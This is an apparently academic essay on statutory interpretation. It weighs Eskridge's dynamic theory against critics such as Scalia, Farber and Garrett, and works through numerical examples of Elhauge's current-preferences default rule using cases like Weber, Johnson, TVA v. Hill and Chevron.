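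Eskridge thought the result was easier to defend on dynamic grounds than on Brennan's. The word "discriminate" can mean treating people differently, or treating them differently out of prejudice. In 1964 many legislators assumed that colour-blind hiring would bring Black workers into better jobs, so they saw no need to choose between colour-blindness and integration. By 1979 experience had shown that colour-blind hiring would not by itself produce integration, because equal treatment in the present did not undo the effects of past exclusion.

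The law around Title VII had changed as well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that job requirements that disproportionately excluded Black applicants and served no business need could violate the Act, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Black workers could therefore sue Kaiser over its old demand for craft experience, and white workers could sue over its remedy if that remedy was illegal. Justice Harry Blackmun gave this predicament as a main reason for voting with the majority.

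These changes are hard to sort into facts and preferences. One new fact was that colour-blind hiring worked slowly, and the legislators of 1964 might have changed their minds had they known it. But some of them would probably have opposed racial preferences whatever the facts, so a judge cannot reach Brennan's result just by asking what the old legislature would have wanted had it known the new facts. The judge also has to decide which of that legislature's two aims matters more now.

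### Scalia's objection in *Johnson*

Eight years later the Court extended *Weber* to sex and to public employers. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a county agency in California had promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, whose interview score was two points higher. No woman held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs, and its affirmative action plan allowed it to consider sex. The agency won by six votes to three. Brennan, again writing for the majority, noted in a footnote that Congress had not amended Title VII to reject *Weber*, and inferred that the Court had read the statute correctly.

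In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the footnote rested on the "patently false premise" that a reading should be judged by what the current Congress desires rather than by what the law meant as enacted. He added that even a judge who accepted the premise could learn little from silence, because Congress may leave a ruling alone for many reasons other than approval.

He had another objection, which would apply even if Congress did express a view. Suppose a statute requires hospitals to treat poor patients and pays them a subsidy for doing so, and some legislators accepted the subsidy only to get the treatment rule passed. A court then misreads the statute and removes the subsidy. Those legislators would have no reason to vote to restore it, since they now have the treatment rule without it. Their current wishes about one clause are therefore weak evidence of the bargain that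 produced the statute.

Eskridge's best answer is that Scalia assumes what he needs to prove. A judge can measure a reading against "the law as enacted" only if the enacted law settled the point, and in that case Eskridge would usually follow it too. If the meaning of "discriminate" was unsettled in 1964, a judge who looks only at 1964 still has to choose one. Eskridge's argument for *Weber* also rests on the changed context of employment law, not on congressional silence.

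The hospital example is harder for him. Congress added the clause on preferential treatment during the negotiations that got the Civil Rights Act through the Senate, so it looks very much like part of a bargain. According to Brennan, the bargain gave employers freedom from government-imposed quotas, a freedom Kaiser was using when it adopted its plan. The memorandum by Clark and Case makes it hard to accept that this is what supporters had promised.

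### Farber's reply

Farber (1989), in *Statutory Interpretation and Legislative Supremacy*, examined how much of dynamic theory legislative supremacy rules out. He compared judges to officers under orders. On a strong view of supremacy, officers do only what headquarters has directed and have no policy of their own. On the weaker view, which Farber held, they may use judgement when orders are missing or unclear but may never disobey a clear one. He counted a statutory order as clear only if the text and legislative history together leave no real doubt.

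Farber concedes a good deal to Eskridge. He expressly allows judges to consider present public opinion when a statute is ambiguous, and to adapt a statute to facts its makers could not have foreseen, as in *K Mart v. Cartier* (1988). That case concerned a 1930 tariff law that restricted imports of foreign goods carrying American-owned trademarks. Brennan argued that the law could not have been aimed at goods made abroad under licence from the trademark's owner, because trademark law in 1930 did not permit such licences. He compared the case to applying a nineteenth-century law on flame-spewing ovens to microwaves. Scalia refused to rewrite the law for the benefit of "Congresses long since called home".

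Farber preferred Brennan's approach, but only when it is clear that the enacting legislature did not foresee the change and that the change has carried the statute beyond its original purpose. Scalia himself had suggested these limits.

Farber did not think a change in public opinion justified disregarding a statute's clear command. Some dynamic theorists argued that legislators would want courts to do so, but he thought legislators generally don't intend a law to lapse when it becomes unpopular. He also rejected Calabresi's view that legislative inertia is a defect. Bicameral legislatures and their procedural rules are supposed to make laws outlive the coalitions that passed them, and without such rules policy might change with every shift in the majority.

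His model was *TVA v. Hill* (1978), in which the Supreme Court stopped work on the Tellico Dam in Tennessee to save a small fish, the snail darter. The Endangered Species Act told federal agencies to ensure that their projects did not jeopardise endangered species. But Congress had kept funding the dam, and its appropriations committees believed the Tennessee Valley Authority could lawfully finish it. The Court held that legislators who vote for funds may assume the agency will spend them lawfully.

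Congress then created a cabinet-level committee that could grant exemptions, but the committee refused one for the dam. Congress finally added a clause to a spending bill, authorising the dam regardless of any other law. Farber called the clause a prime example of pork-barrel politics, but thought the Court had been right to make Congress confront the choice. A judge who had guessed Congress's current preferences from its earlier spending votes would have predicted the outcome correctly, but Congress would not have had to make the decision itself.

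On *Weber*, Farber sided with Rehnquist. He thought the text and debates clearly ruled out plans like Kaiser's, which required no evidence that the employer itself had discriminated. But he would not have overruled the case. He argued that legislators who pass a bill can't know whether future judicial mistakes will help or hurt them, and they value stability, so they would want courts to give precedents some weight. Justice John Paul Stevens similarly followed *Weber* in *Johnson*, even though he believed it conflicted with what the legislators of 1964 intended.

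Farber and Eskridge therefore disagree less about theory than about when a statute is clear. Both would let a judge consider the present-day context when a statute leaves a question open. Farber thought "discriminate" in its context plainly meant treating people differently because of race, while Eskridge thought the word had two senses and the legislature had not faced the choice between them.

Stability also matters to litigants. In *The Injustice of Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*, D'Amato (1996) objects that legislators make rules for future disputes, whereas judges apply their new readings to what the parties have already done. He cites Gene Arline, a Florida teacher whose school board dismissed her after relapses of tuberculosis. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that a 1973 law on disability discrimination could cover a contagious disease. The trial court then found that she had posed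 no threat to her pupils and ordered the board to reinstate her or pay her $768,724.

The objection is fair, but the case is an odd example of it. Brennan's opinion relied on the law's original purpose of protecting people from prejudice and ignorance, so a judge loyal to the Congress of 1973 could have written the same opinion.

### Values that could not pass

Elhauge instead objects that Eskridge lets judges consider values that lack the votes to become law. Elhauge would also have judges look to current preferences when a statute is ambiguous, but only to enactable ones. There are always many values without the votes, and they conflict, so a judge who may pick among them can usually find one that agrees with his or her own politics.

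In *Statutory Interpretation as Diplomacy*, Brudney accepts Eskridge's account of how courts behave and adds that judges often help create the changes they then rely on. *Weber* fits this description because much of the legal pressure on Kaiser came from *Griggs*, an earlier decision of the same Court. Congress responds slowly and with difficulty, so a court can move the law some distance in this way before anyone stops it.

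Under Elhauge's rule, a judge deciding *Weber* would consider narrower evidence. The judge would look for official action, and only if the text was ambiguous. In January 1979, five months before the ruling, the federal agency responsible for Title VII issued guidelines that approved reasonable voluntary plans. These would count as official action, but they offered modest support because the agency had no power to make binding rules under Title VII. General beliefs about racial justice in 1979 would not count, even if widely held.

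A defender of Eskridge can reply that Elhauge's test favours whoever benefits from deadlock. If one chamber blocks every change, a judge applying the test follows the last preferences that could have become law. These may be the preferences of a legislature elected fifty years ago, and they could not pass today either. Michell makes a related point about democratic arguments against updating: if a judge's reading is suspect because no present majority voted for it, so is an obsolete statute.

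Judges can also draw present values from the law rather than from their own sense of the public mood. *The Location and Limits of Dynamic Statutory Interpretation in Modern Judicial Reasoning* argues that evolutive arguments are justified where they make the statute more consistent with modern doctrine in related areas of law, or where they carry out the original directive better than mechanically repeating the old answer would. A judge who follows a pattern in later statutes, as the Court did in *Hutcheson*, relies on law that legislatures enacted. In *Bob Jones* (1983), too, the justices could cite civil rights laws as well as public sentiment.

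Where the judge has such material, Eskridge and Elhauge will often agree. They disagree when the later statutes are missing, or when their supporters could no longer get them passed, and the judge must rely on opinion outside the legislature or on a principle such as protection for disadvantaged groups. Eskridge can defend that principle openly, because some groups rarely get their concerns onto the legislative agenda, and a rule that counts only enactable preferences will seldom count theirs. But this is an argument for correcting the current legislature, and a judge who served as an honest agent of either the enacting or the current legislature would have no authority to act on it.

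## Why would an enacting legislature want courts to follow its successors?

In Elhauge's account, judges are honest agents of the enacting legislature, yet they often fill gaps in its statutes according to the preferences of a later one. This is consistent only if the enacting legislature would have chosen that arrangement. Elhauge argues that it would, though he admits that the claim sounds wrong. He accepts that a legislature that has just passed a statute would want courts to follow its own preferences when reading that statute. But courts need a general rule for filling gaps, and that rule also covers every older statute still in force.

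### One rule for old statutes and new ones

Under an enactor preferences default rule, a court in 2100 will fill the gaps in a statute passed by the Congress of 2000 as that Congress would have wished. But the same rule requires a court in 2000 to fill the gaps in a statute of 1900 as the Congress of 1900 would have wished. Under a current preferences default rule, the Congress of 2000 gives up its say over how courts fill the gaps in its own statutes in 2100, and in return gains a say over the gaps in all the older statutes that courts apply while it is in office.

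Elhauge thinks almost any legislature would give up influence over how its own statutes are read later in exchange for influence over how older statutes are read now. Its members and voters live mainly under laws that other people wrote. By 2100 nearly everyone who held the preferences of 2000 will be dead. Even over twenty years, many voters leave or die, and others change their minds as their circumstances change.

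The trade covers only gaps, because courts follow clear text under either rule. A legislature that feels strongly about a point can therefore protect it by writing clearly. Elhauge also uses "legislature" to mean a distinctive political coalition, which can outlast a single two-year Congress. If the same coalition wins the next election, it has little to fear from its successor.

Here Elhauge disagrees with Ferejohn and Weingast, whose honest agent gets as close to the enacting legislature's wishes as the risk of an override allows. They considered only the statutes that legislature passed. Elhauge argues that an agent with the same loyalty would choose a different rule once older statutes are counted too.

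### The trade in numbers

Elhauge makes the comparison in words. The following inequality is a reconstruction of it. A legislature should prefer the current preferences default rule if:

number now × importance now × accuracy gained now > number later × importance later × accuracy lost later

- The number now is how many ambiguities in older statutes courts resolve while the legislature is in office. The number later is how many ambiguities in its own statutes they resolve after it has gone.
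- Importance is how much the legislature cares about each ambiguity.
- Accuracy is the chance that a court's reading matches what the legislature wants. The inequality uses the difference in that chance between the two rules.

If a court resolves an ambiguity in a statute while the legislature that passed it is still in office, it makes no difference whether the court follows the enacting legislature or the current one, because they are the same.

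Suppose courts will resolve 1,000 ambiguities in older statutes during the legislature's time in office, and the legislature gives each an importance of 1. Suppose also that courts match its wishes 70 per cent of the time if they follow current preferences, and 50 per cent if they follow those of the earlier legislatures. The legislature's gain from courts following current preferences is then 1,000 × 1 × 0.2 = 200.

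After the enacting legislature leaves office, courts will resolve 300 ambiguities in its statutes. It cares slightly less about these cases, weighting each at 0.8, because many of its supporters will no longer be around. Courts would match its wishes 65 per cent of the time if they tried to, and 35 per cent if they followed its successors. Having courts follow its successors therefore loses it 300 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 72, which is less than it gains from the trade, so it should accept.

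All these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 1,000 and the 300. Elhauge points out that courts in 2000 were interpreting many more older statutes than the Congress of 2000 would add, but counting ambiguities instead of statutes gives a less favourable answer. Suppose every legislature leaves behind 300 ambiguities, and courts resolve 30 of them under each of the next ten legislatures. During any one legislature's term, courts then resolve 30 ambiguities from each of its ten predecessors, or 300 in total, which is the same number it leaves behind.

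On that assumption, the number on the "now" side is larger only if the legislature leaves fewer ambiguities than its predecessors did. With 300 on both sides, the example gives 60 now against 72, so the legislature should refuse the trade. An unusually busy legislature would lose even more by accepting it. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on importance and accuracy.

### When one legislature's wishes are easier to find

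Elhauge's case is easiest to make when a court can estimate current preferences but can't tell what the enacting legislature would have wanted. This happens often, because the enacting legislature may never have considered the question, or the record of its views may be lost. If trying to follow its wishes would improve the court's accuracy by only 0.02, the loss in the example falls from 72 to about 5. The legislature gives up almost nothing, so it should accept the trade even if it cares a good deal more about its own statutes than about older ones.

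If a court can estimate both legislatures' preferences equally well, the choice depends on how much the enacting legislature cares about present and future law. Suppose it gives present law a weight of 1 and future law a weight of 0.8. With 300 ambiguities and a change in accuracy of 0.25 on both sides, it gains 300 × 1 × 0.25 = 75 and loses 300 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 60. It should still want courts to follow its successors, but only because it cares more about the law its supporters live under now than about law they may never see.

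The trade may fail when the enacting legislature's wishes are easier to estimate than the current one's, because a legislature gains little when a court misjudges what it wants. The enacting legislature at least debated the subject and built a majority around it, whereas the current one may never have considered it. If following current preferences raises accuracy by only 0.05, the gain in the original example is 50, which is less than 72. Elhauge accepts that the trade can fail in this way.

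In theory, a judge could set the poorer evidence of current preferences against the fading interest of a long-departed legislature, and do so afresh for each statute. Elhauge thinks this unworkable. He would instead insist on reliable official action, with a somewhat lower standard when the statute is very old or its makers' wishes are obscure. Without that requirement, the trade would often be a bad one. (Whether official action is reliable enough is a separate dispute.)

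### Do legislators care most about their own laws?

In *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules*, a 2009 review of Elhauge's book, the law professor Elizabeth Garrett doubts that legislators would accept having courts follow their successors. Legislators spend much more time drafting bills than overseeing old statutes. They compete for seats on the committees that handle the subjects they or their constituents care about, and they spend years becoming experts in those subjects. They may have no informed opinion about a law they have never thought of amending.

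These objections about importance can reverse the result. If a legislature cares four units about each of its own ambiguities, the loss becomes 300 × 4 × 0.3 = 360, which exceeds the gain of 200. The break-even point is about 2.2 units. Uninformed legislators would also care less about the older ambiguities. If these have an average importance of 0.3, the gain falls to 60, and a loss of 72 would outweigh it.

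Elhauge replies that legislators may have a personal stake in their statutes, but "probably not in the statutory ambiguities they enacted". He thinks an ambiguity usually means the legislature didn't foresee the question, deliberately left it open, or didn't think it was worth settling.

He also denies that passing a law on a subject shows a special interest in it. In 2002, Congress was dealing with accounting abuses that had inflated share prices, which showed that it wanted to change accounting law. But it may still have cared more about civil rights or the environment, where earlier laws already gave it much of what it wanted.

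Garrett answers that a new majority, or a president from a different party, will rarely be satisfied with existing law on important subjects. That seems right, but it partly supports Elhauge, because a majority that dislikes much of the law it inherits has more to gain from influencing how courts read it. Garrett acknowledges that Elhauge's rule would give such a majority wider influence, and calls his claim plausible but not fully convincing.

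Elhauge also thinks that even if officials do take pride in their own statutes, the judge ultimately answers to the political community, whose preferences become law through elections and legislative procedure. He gives the same reply to the suggestion that politicians might welcome rulings they dislike because they can campaign against them. He doubts that they do, since a 1998 study found that fewer than 2 per cent of the Supreme Court's statutory rulings attracted enough public attention for a political poll. But even if they did, he writes, a judge would have no more duty to help them than a company officer has to help a corrupt board.

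Garrett objects that legislatures, not political communities, pass laws. Legislators who wanted an honest agent would presumably want it to serve them rather than the political community. Her objection is strong because Elhauge relies on what the enacting legislature would choose. The more he discounts what its members want, the less reason he has to say they would consent to his rule.

### The civil rights laws of the 1960s

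Elhauge tests his argument on the Congresses that passed the civil rights and voting rights laws of the 1960s, whose members were as likely as any legislators to have a special stake in their own statutes. He argues that even they should have accepted less influence over how later courts read those laws in exchange for more influence over how courts read older statutes while they held office. His reason is that race relations also depended on statutes about tax, education, health care, government contracts and crime, as well as on civil rights laws from the Civil War era.

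*Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co.* (1968) shows what a sitting legislature can gain from the reading of an old statute. A developer had refused to sell Joseph Lee Jones a house because he was Black, and the Supreme Court held that a law of 1866 barred private sellers from discriminating by race. The ruling gave the Congress of 1968, which had passed its own fair housing law two months earlier, a result that fitted its policy without another vote. It isn't an open use of Elhauge's rule, though, because the Court said it was following the Congress of 1866.

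In return, according to Elhauge, the Congresses of the 1960s would have given up their say over fairly minor questions in their own statutes. Any question that mattered intensely to them would probably matter intensely to later legislatures too, which would override any reading they disliked.

*Weber* is a difficult case for this view. Whether an employer could prefer Black workers was one of the most fiercely disputed points in the 1964 bill. If the statute clearly banned such preferences, Elhauge's rule would not apply. But if "discriminate" was ambiguous, as Eskridge thought, the legislators of 1964 would probably have rated the importance of that ambiguity far above 0.8.

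Elhauge points out that even an extraordinary legislature would eventually prefer the current preferences default rule, because even an intense interest fades as the people who held it die. He also doubts that judges could fairly decide which legislatures were extraordinary, since judges will tend to see preferences they share as more special than others. That is a good reason for courts to use one rule throughout, but it doesn't show that the legislators of 1964 would have agreed to it.

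He adds that courts may not need either default rule here. By writing the main civil rights laws in broad terms, Congress may have left courts to develop the law themselves, as it did with the competition statutes.

### Clauses left vague on purpose

Garrett thinks Elhauge overestimates how easily legislators can write clearly. They may draft a clause hastily on the chamber floor to record a last-minute deal. They may think a clause is clear because they know the background, while a court that doesn't know it finds the clause ambiguous. Or they may leave a clause vague because they care about it so much that they can't agree on anything more precise.

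Her example of deliberate vagueness is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). President George H. W. Bush had vetoed a civil rights bill in 1990 that expressly covered some older cases. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 said only that it would take effect "upon enactment", which left open whether it applied to lawsuits already under way. The Supreme Court thought leaving out the 1990 bill's explicit wording was probably one of the compromises that got the 1991 Act passed.

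Congressional staff also describe vague drafting as a result of disagreement. In *Inside Statutory Interpretation*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) surveyed 137 staff members who worked on legislation in 2011 and 2012. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, 99 per cent of them named the need for consensus as a reason for ambiguity. Almost as many named complexity (93 per cent), lack of time (92 per cent) and a wish to leave the decision to an agency (91 per cent). These answers count against the idea that ambiguities usually concern matters nobody much cared about.

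However, legislators can all care about a question without agreeing on the answer. If a clause is vague because they were split, there may have been no enactable preference for a court to follow. Suppose such clauses have an importance of 4, but trying to follow the enacting legislature would improve a court's accuracy by only 0.05. The loss is 300 × 4 × 0.05 = 60, which is still less than a gain of 200. An enactor preferences default rule would have done little to protect these legislators, even though they cared a great deal about the question.

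Garrett replies that legislators who leave a clause vague expect to keep fighting over it before agencies and courts, and probably don't intend later Congresses to influence its reading without amending it. But an agency's position often changes when a new president appoints its leaders, so legislators who leave a question to an agency must expect later officials to influence the answer. Elhauge's rule treats the agency's ruling as official action.

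Vague words that conceal an agreement are a more serious problem for his argument. Droske (2008), in *Congressional Polarization Due to Maximizing Political Satisfaction*, cites the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. To win over moderates, the bill's strongest supporters had to let agencies keep existing procedures that served other environmental laws. In *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), an appeals court read the ambiguous word "appropriate" broadly and required new procedures anyway.

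The court decided the case less than two years after the Act passed, so the conflict wasn't between distant legislatures. But the case shows that an ambiguous word can be part of a bargain that legislators care about and that a court could discover. Importance and accuracy are then both high, as in the calculation that gave a loss of 360, and the enacting legislature should refuse the trade. Droske suggests that courts follow current preferences only when they can't readily determine what the enacting legislature wanted. This would protect such bargains, but Elhauge would have to give up following current preferences when both legislatures' wishes are equally easy to find.

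The survey also suggests how much drafters care about later readings of their statutes. More than 90 per cent of the staff told Gluck and Bressman that one purpose of committee reports and similar records is to influence how courts read ambiguities and disputed terms. Most also opposed forward-looking interpretation by judges and saw these records as a limit on judicial discretion.

This casts some doubt on the claim that legislators have little stake in how courts resolve their statutes' ambiguities. But committee staff write many of the records themselves and may overrate them, as Gluck and Bressman acknowledge. Their answers also don't show how far ahead they were thinking. Under Elhauge's rule, legislators could still influence a court next year, because the same coalition will probably still be in office, but they would give up influence over a court in forty years.

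### How much rare signals matter

Garrett also argues that the promised influence over older statutes is much smaller than it sounds, because little official action reliably shows what the current legislature wants. Agencies issue many rulings, but these may not reflect the legislature's preferences, and few later statutes show its view of an old clause. Droske makes a similar point. Elhauge himself says the rule matters mainly in marginal areas where the current legislature is unlikely to act, or will act only after a delay, which seems much less than influence over every statute.

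But the rarity of usable signals reduces the legislature's loss as well as its gain. Without a usable signal, a court tries to follow the enacting legislature under either rule, so the choice of rule makes no difference. If courts have a usable signal for one ambiguity in ten, the gain becomes 100 × 1 × 0.2 = 20 and the loss becomes 30 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 7.2. Both are a tenth of what they were, so the legislature should still accept.

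The objection works only if courts have signals less often for the older ambiguities they resolve now than for the ambiguities they later resolve in this legislature's own statutes. Suppose the rates are one in ten and four in ten. The gain is still 20, but the loss rises to 28.8. A deadlocked legislature might face this problem if it sends few signals and is then replaced by a more productive coalition. So might a legislature whose main statutes set up busy agencies, since those agencies will keep issuing rulings on the statutes under later governments.

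Low stakes may also explain why legislators have shown so little interest in the question, since few would spend time on a general rule that seldom changes a result.

### What legislatures have written down

Garrett observes that no legislature has enacted a current preferences default rule, and that Elhauge cites no legislator who has asked for one. By Elhauge's own count, about 80 per cent of state legislatures have explicitly or implicitly directed courts to consider the enacting legislature's intent and the legislative history. Elhauge treats state codes as evidence of what legislatures want when he defends other default rules, and Garrett asks why they should count for less here.

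Elhauge thinks Congress has not adopted a substantial code of interpretation because it is fairly happy with what courts already do. But he also argues that legislatures leave many rules in place that they dislike, so by his own standards Congress's inaction is weak evidence of approval. The lack of a current preferences code is weak evidence for the same reason. The 80 per cent figure deserves more weight than this inaction because it records what legislatures have done.

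Minnesota's code is an example of such instructions. When a law's words are not explicit, courts may consider the circumstances of its enactment, the "contemporaneous legislative history", and "legislative and administrative interpretations of the statute", which could include an agency's recent ruling. Much of this fits Elhauge's approach, because he too relies on legislative history when current preferences are unclear. But the code does not direct courts to put current preferences first.

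Congress writes rules of interpretation, usually for one statute at a time. Shobe (2022), in *Congressional Rules of Interpretation*, searched editions of the United States Code going back to 1946 and found thousands of these rules. Hundreds concern whether a federal statute displaces state law. Shobe also found that such rules have become more common in recent decades.

This pattern can support either side. Garrett would expect it of legislators who care most about their own laws. But it also fits Elhauge's view, which allows any legislature to avoid a default rule by giving clear instructions in the statute itself, as these provisions do. Shobe notes that people might think a general rule for all statutes would not bind later Congresses, which may help explain why Congress has not adopted one of either kind.

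On the whole, the record favours Garrett. State legislatures and congressional staff often direct courts to the enacting legislature, and she found no clear sign that any legislature wants courts to put its successors first. But legislators have had no occasion to vote on whether to give up later influence over their own statutes in exchange for present influence over earlier legislatures' statutes.

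### Wanting both advantages

If a legislature did not have to make this trade, it would want courts to follow current preferences while it is in office and to keep following its preferences in its own statutes after it leaves. In the original example, it would get 200 + 72 = 272. Elhauge admits that every legislature would prefer this.

Elhauge mentions a possible example from the New Deal, the reforms that President Franklin Roosevelt's coalition began in the 1930s. According to Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, Congress wanted judges to defer to federal agencies while that coalition controlled the agencies, and to restrain them once its opponents were likely to take over soon. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required courts to decide all relevant questions of law. Elhauge thought later judges had in effect read that requirement narrowly by deferring to agencies,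 as they did until *Loper Bright*.

But every other legislature can do the same. Suppose each one passes a law requiring courts to read its statutes according to its own preferences forever. A new legislature then inherits its predecessors' rules and needs, say, half its time in office to repeal them, so it gains only 100 from the older statutes. Its own rule lasts only until its successors repeal it, and is worth perhaps 7 instead of 72. The table shows what one legislature gets, depending on what it and the others do.

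| This legislature's choice | Other legislatures hold back | Other legislatures favour themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 200 | 100 |
| Favour itself | 272 | 107 |

Each legislature gets more by favouring itself, whatever the others do. But if they all do so, each gets 107 instead of the 200 it could have had. Elhauge calls this a "trans-temporal collective action problem", meaning that legislatures in different periods would all benefit if they all showed restraint, but none can rely on the others to do so.

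Allowing later legislatures to repeal a self-favouring rule doesn't solve the problem. Repeal may never reach the agenda, and even when it succeeds, the new legislature loses influence while it waits. Worse, a legislature that repeals its predecessors' rule has a strong incentive to replace it with one that favours itself.

Elhauge therefore wants courts to read such laws narrowly, and thinks that even clear ones probably violate the US Constitution. Each Congress has the same legislative power as its predecessors, and he argues that one Congress may not use a rule of interpretation to increase its influence by reducing that of later ones. A country could still replace the current preferences default rule through a constitutional amendment, which would bind every legislature equally.

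Garrett accepts that preventing any single legislature from changing the rule may be the right solution, but she argues that this changes the kind of claim Elhauge makes. He began with the descriptive claim that the enacting legislature would want courts to follow its successors. He now concedes that it would want this only for other legislatures' statutes. The case for applying the rule to its own statutes therefore depends on the normative claim that one legislature should not gain influence at the expense of the rest.

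Elhauge can reply that he was always asking which single rule a legislature would choose for all statutes. Given that restriction, and enough weight on the present, his conclusion follows. But the restriction comes from a judgement that legislatures in different periods should have equal standing, not from the enacting legislature's own choice. That is a reasonable principle for a court to adopt. A judge who applies it against the known wishes of the legislature that passed the statute is being fair to all legislatures, but can't claim to be simply carrying out that legislature's orders.

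## Can a court know what the current legislature would enact?

Treating legislatures of different periods as equals helps only if a court can find out what the current one wants. Elhauge expects judges to get this wrong fairly often, so he puts five limits on the current preferences default rule.

### Elhauge's five limits

Courts may use the rule only to resolve ambiguities, partly because only the enacting legislature completed the lawmaking procedure and because people can fairly rely on clear words. Elhauge adds that when a statute's meaning is clear, a judge who asks what today's legislature would prefer creates a risk of error. When the statute leaves the question open, the judge has to estimate some legislature's wishes anyway. The current legislature's wishes may be easier to estimate, since its members use words as the judge does and face the same circumstances.

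However, judges decide when a statute is ambiguous, which Droske notes gives them considerable discretion. Garrett adds that Elhauge takes no position on what evidence judges may use to make that decision, so the rule could decide many more cases under some judges than under others.

The rule also matters mainly where new legislation is unlikely or slow, since a legislature that cares enough about a question can pass a law on it. Courts will therefore mostly need to know the legislature's wishes on subjects it pays little attention to, where there may be little evidence of what it wants.

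The preferences must also be enactable, so the wishes of a single chamber or party don't count. Elhauge argues that no legislature would want judges to take sides in a deadlock, because that would give more influence to judges rather than to anyone who could pass a law. He also thinks it would undermine the US Constitution. The Senate can block a bill that representatives of most of the population support, the House can block one that most of the states support, and the president can veto either. A judge who followed the House alone would let it get its way without the agreement of the Senate or the president.

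The fourth limit requires official action. Elhauge doesn't want readings to change with every shift in the opinion polls, because people couldn't plan around such a law, and so it would do little to advance anyone's policy.

Finally, a legislature can opt out by writing clearly. Suppose a statute gives people 30 days to appeal rather than "a reasonable time". The fixed limit will sometimes produce a bad result, but Elhauge assumes that the legislature accepted this because it was more worried about judges' mistakes. A court that later changed the 30 days to suit a new legislature would override that choice.

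Garrett replies that general words can also be a deliberate choice. For example, an environmental statute might regulate any chemical with certain harmful properties because its drafters expect scientists to discover more such chemicals. They want the list of chemicals to change but the properties that trigger regulation to stay the same. A judge who mistakes this breadth for ambiguity could use a later legislature's preferences to change those properties too.

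### Honest mistakes and disguised opinions

Elhauge distinguishes two costs of letting judges estimate current preferences. Error costs arise when judges honestly try to work out what the legislature wants and get it wrong. Agency costs arise when judges pursue their own views while claiming to follow the legislature.

Suppose today's legislature would enact 45 on the scale from 0 to 100. One judge misunderstands a recent amendment and settles on 65. Another understands the amendment but wants stricter regulation, and also announces 65. In both cases the law ends up 20 points from what the legislature wants, and the two judges might publish nearly identical opinions. Better evidence would help the honest judge, but it might only help the other write a more convincing opinion.

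Elhauge argues that letting courts follow current preferences would increase agency costs, even if courts could estimate those preferences as well as the old ones. Because current preferences keep changing, judges would have more excuses to reopen a settled reading, and new judges could present their own disagreement with their predecessors as a change in the legislature's wishes. He would therefore keep a court's earlier reading until official action shows that enactable preferences have changed. Official action leaves a public record, which the losing party and other judges can check.

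Elhauge relaxes this standard when the enacting legislature's wishes are obscure or the statute is very old. Suppose a statute from 1890 has three possible readings, and the surviving records are so poor that a court trying to follow the enacting legislature would do no better than chance, matching its wishes about 33 per cent of the time. If looser evidence of current preferences let the court match the wishes of today's legislature 45 per cent of the time, Elhauge would accept that evidence. He also thinks the legislature of 1890 would have little interest left in the result.

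This makes sense as a way to reduce error costs, but it may increase agency costs, because looser evidence gives a judge more room to choose. Garrett objects that judges would apparently also decide for themselves when a statute is old or obscure enough to justify using looser evidence. She expects them to go beyond official action fairly often once they believe their job is to carry out current preferences. A fixed cut-off of, say, 80 years would be arbitrary, but it would at least take part of that decision away from judges.

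### Garrett's objection

Garrett's deeper objection is that a "current enactable preference" has no definite content unless the legislature enacts something. The objection would apply even if every judge were honest.

Her main reason is that Congress seldom votes on one policy at a time. Party leaders and committees combine many policies in a single bill, so a proposal that would fail alone may pass with others. Its chances also depend on the type of bill. Senators can hold up most bills with a filibuster, but not a budget reconciliation bill, which often passes mainly with the majority party's votes. A spending bill may contain enough local projects to win broad support from both parties. But a hostile committee may stop a proposal that most members support.

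A judge who asks what Congress would enact therefore has to imagine a particular bill, procedure and bargain. Different assumptions give different answers, and Garrett thinks the same Congress might be able to enact two conflicting policies, depending on what came with each. Her example is the two main candidates in the 2008 presidential election, who had both voted against bills to fund American troops in Iraq. Each objected to how a bill handled a timetable for withdrawal, so their votes were poor evidence of whether they wanted the troops to have the money.

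Garrett also applies her objection to *Chevron* (1984), in which the Supreme Court accepted the Reagan administration's reading of a clean-air law. That reading treated a whole factory as one source of pollution, whereas an earlier one had counted each smokestack separately. Elhauge counts such agency rules as official action, but Garrett doubts that Congress would have passed this one. Democrats controlled the House, and the 54 Republicans in the Senate were too few to end a filibuster on their own. Reagan might have vetoed the earlier reading if Congress had passed it, so perhaps neither reading could have been enacted in 1984.

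Congress's actions can also be explained in more than one way. In *Bob Jones* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the tax authority's policy of denying tax-exempt status to private schools that discriminated by race. Over the previous twelve years, members of Congress had introduced thirteen bills to reverse the policy, and all had failed. Elhauge thinks Congress saw no need to write the policy into law because it knew the question was before the Court. Garrett suggests that the policy's supporters may instead have feared that such a bill would fail. Two congressmen who opposed the policy had attached limits on its enforcement to spending bills, so opponents could win when the issue was part of at least some larger bills.

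Elhauge partly answers this question in his book by defining enactable preferences to reflect the actual legislative procedure, including hostile committees and threatened vetoes. A judge can use this definition to decide what to consider, but not which of several possible bills to imagine.

He has a better answer to those who would have courts wait for a new statute. Until the legislature acts, the courts' reading of the old statute is the law. A court that refuses to estimate current preferences still has to adopt some reading, and that reading may be further from what the current legislature wants.

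Garrett would look to the enacting legislature instead. It passed an actual bill, through one process and with one set of compromises. A judge may misunderstand those events, but in principle someone with the right training could work out what they meant.

This advantage is smaller when the statute leaves a gap. If the legislature of 1970 never considered the question, its members made no bargain about it. The judge then has to ask what they would have done, which is also a hypothetical question. The record still helps, because it shows who supported the bill and what they gave up to pass it.

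### Two chambers and a short list of readings

The same scale shows how much of Garrett's objection remains when the text allows only a few readings. Suppose courts currently read the 1970 statute as requiring 25, and the text also allows 45 and 65. One chamber wants 60 and the other wants 80. As before, each chamber supports any bill that brings the law closer to what it wants, and the president signs whatever both pass.

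The chamber that wants 60 is 35 points from the present law, so it prefers anything between 25 and 95. The chamber that wants 80 is 55 points away, so it prefers anything above 25. Both would therefore vote for any bill between 25 and 95, which means the legislature could enact a law at 30 or at 90.

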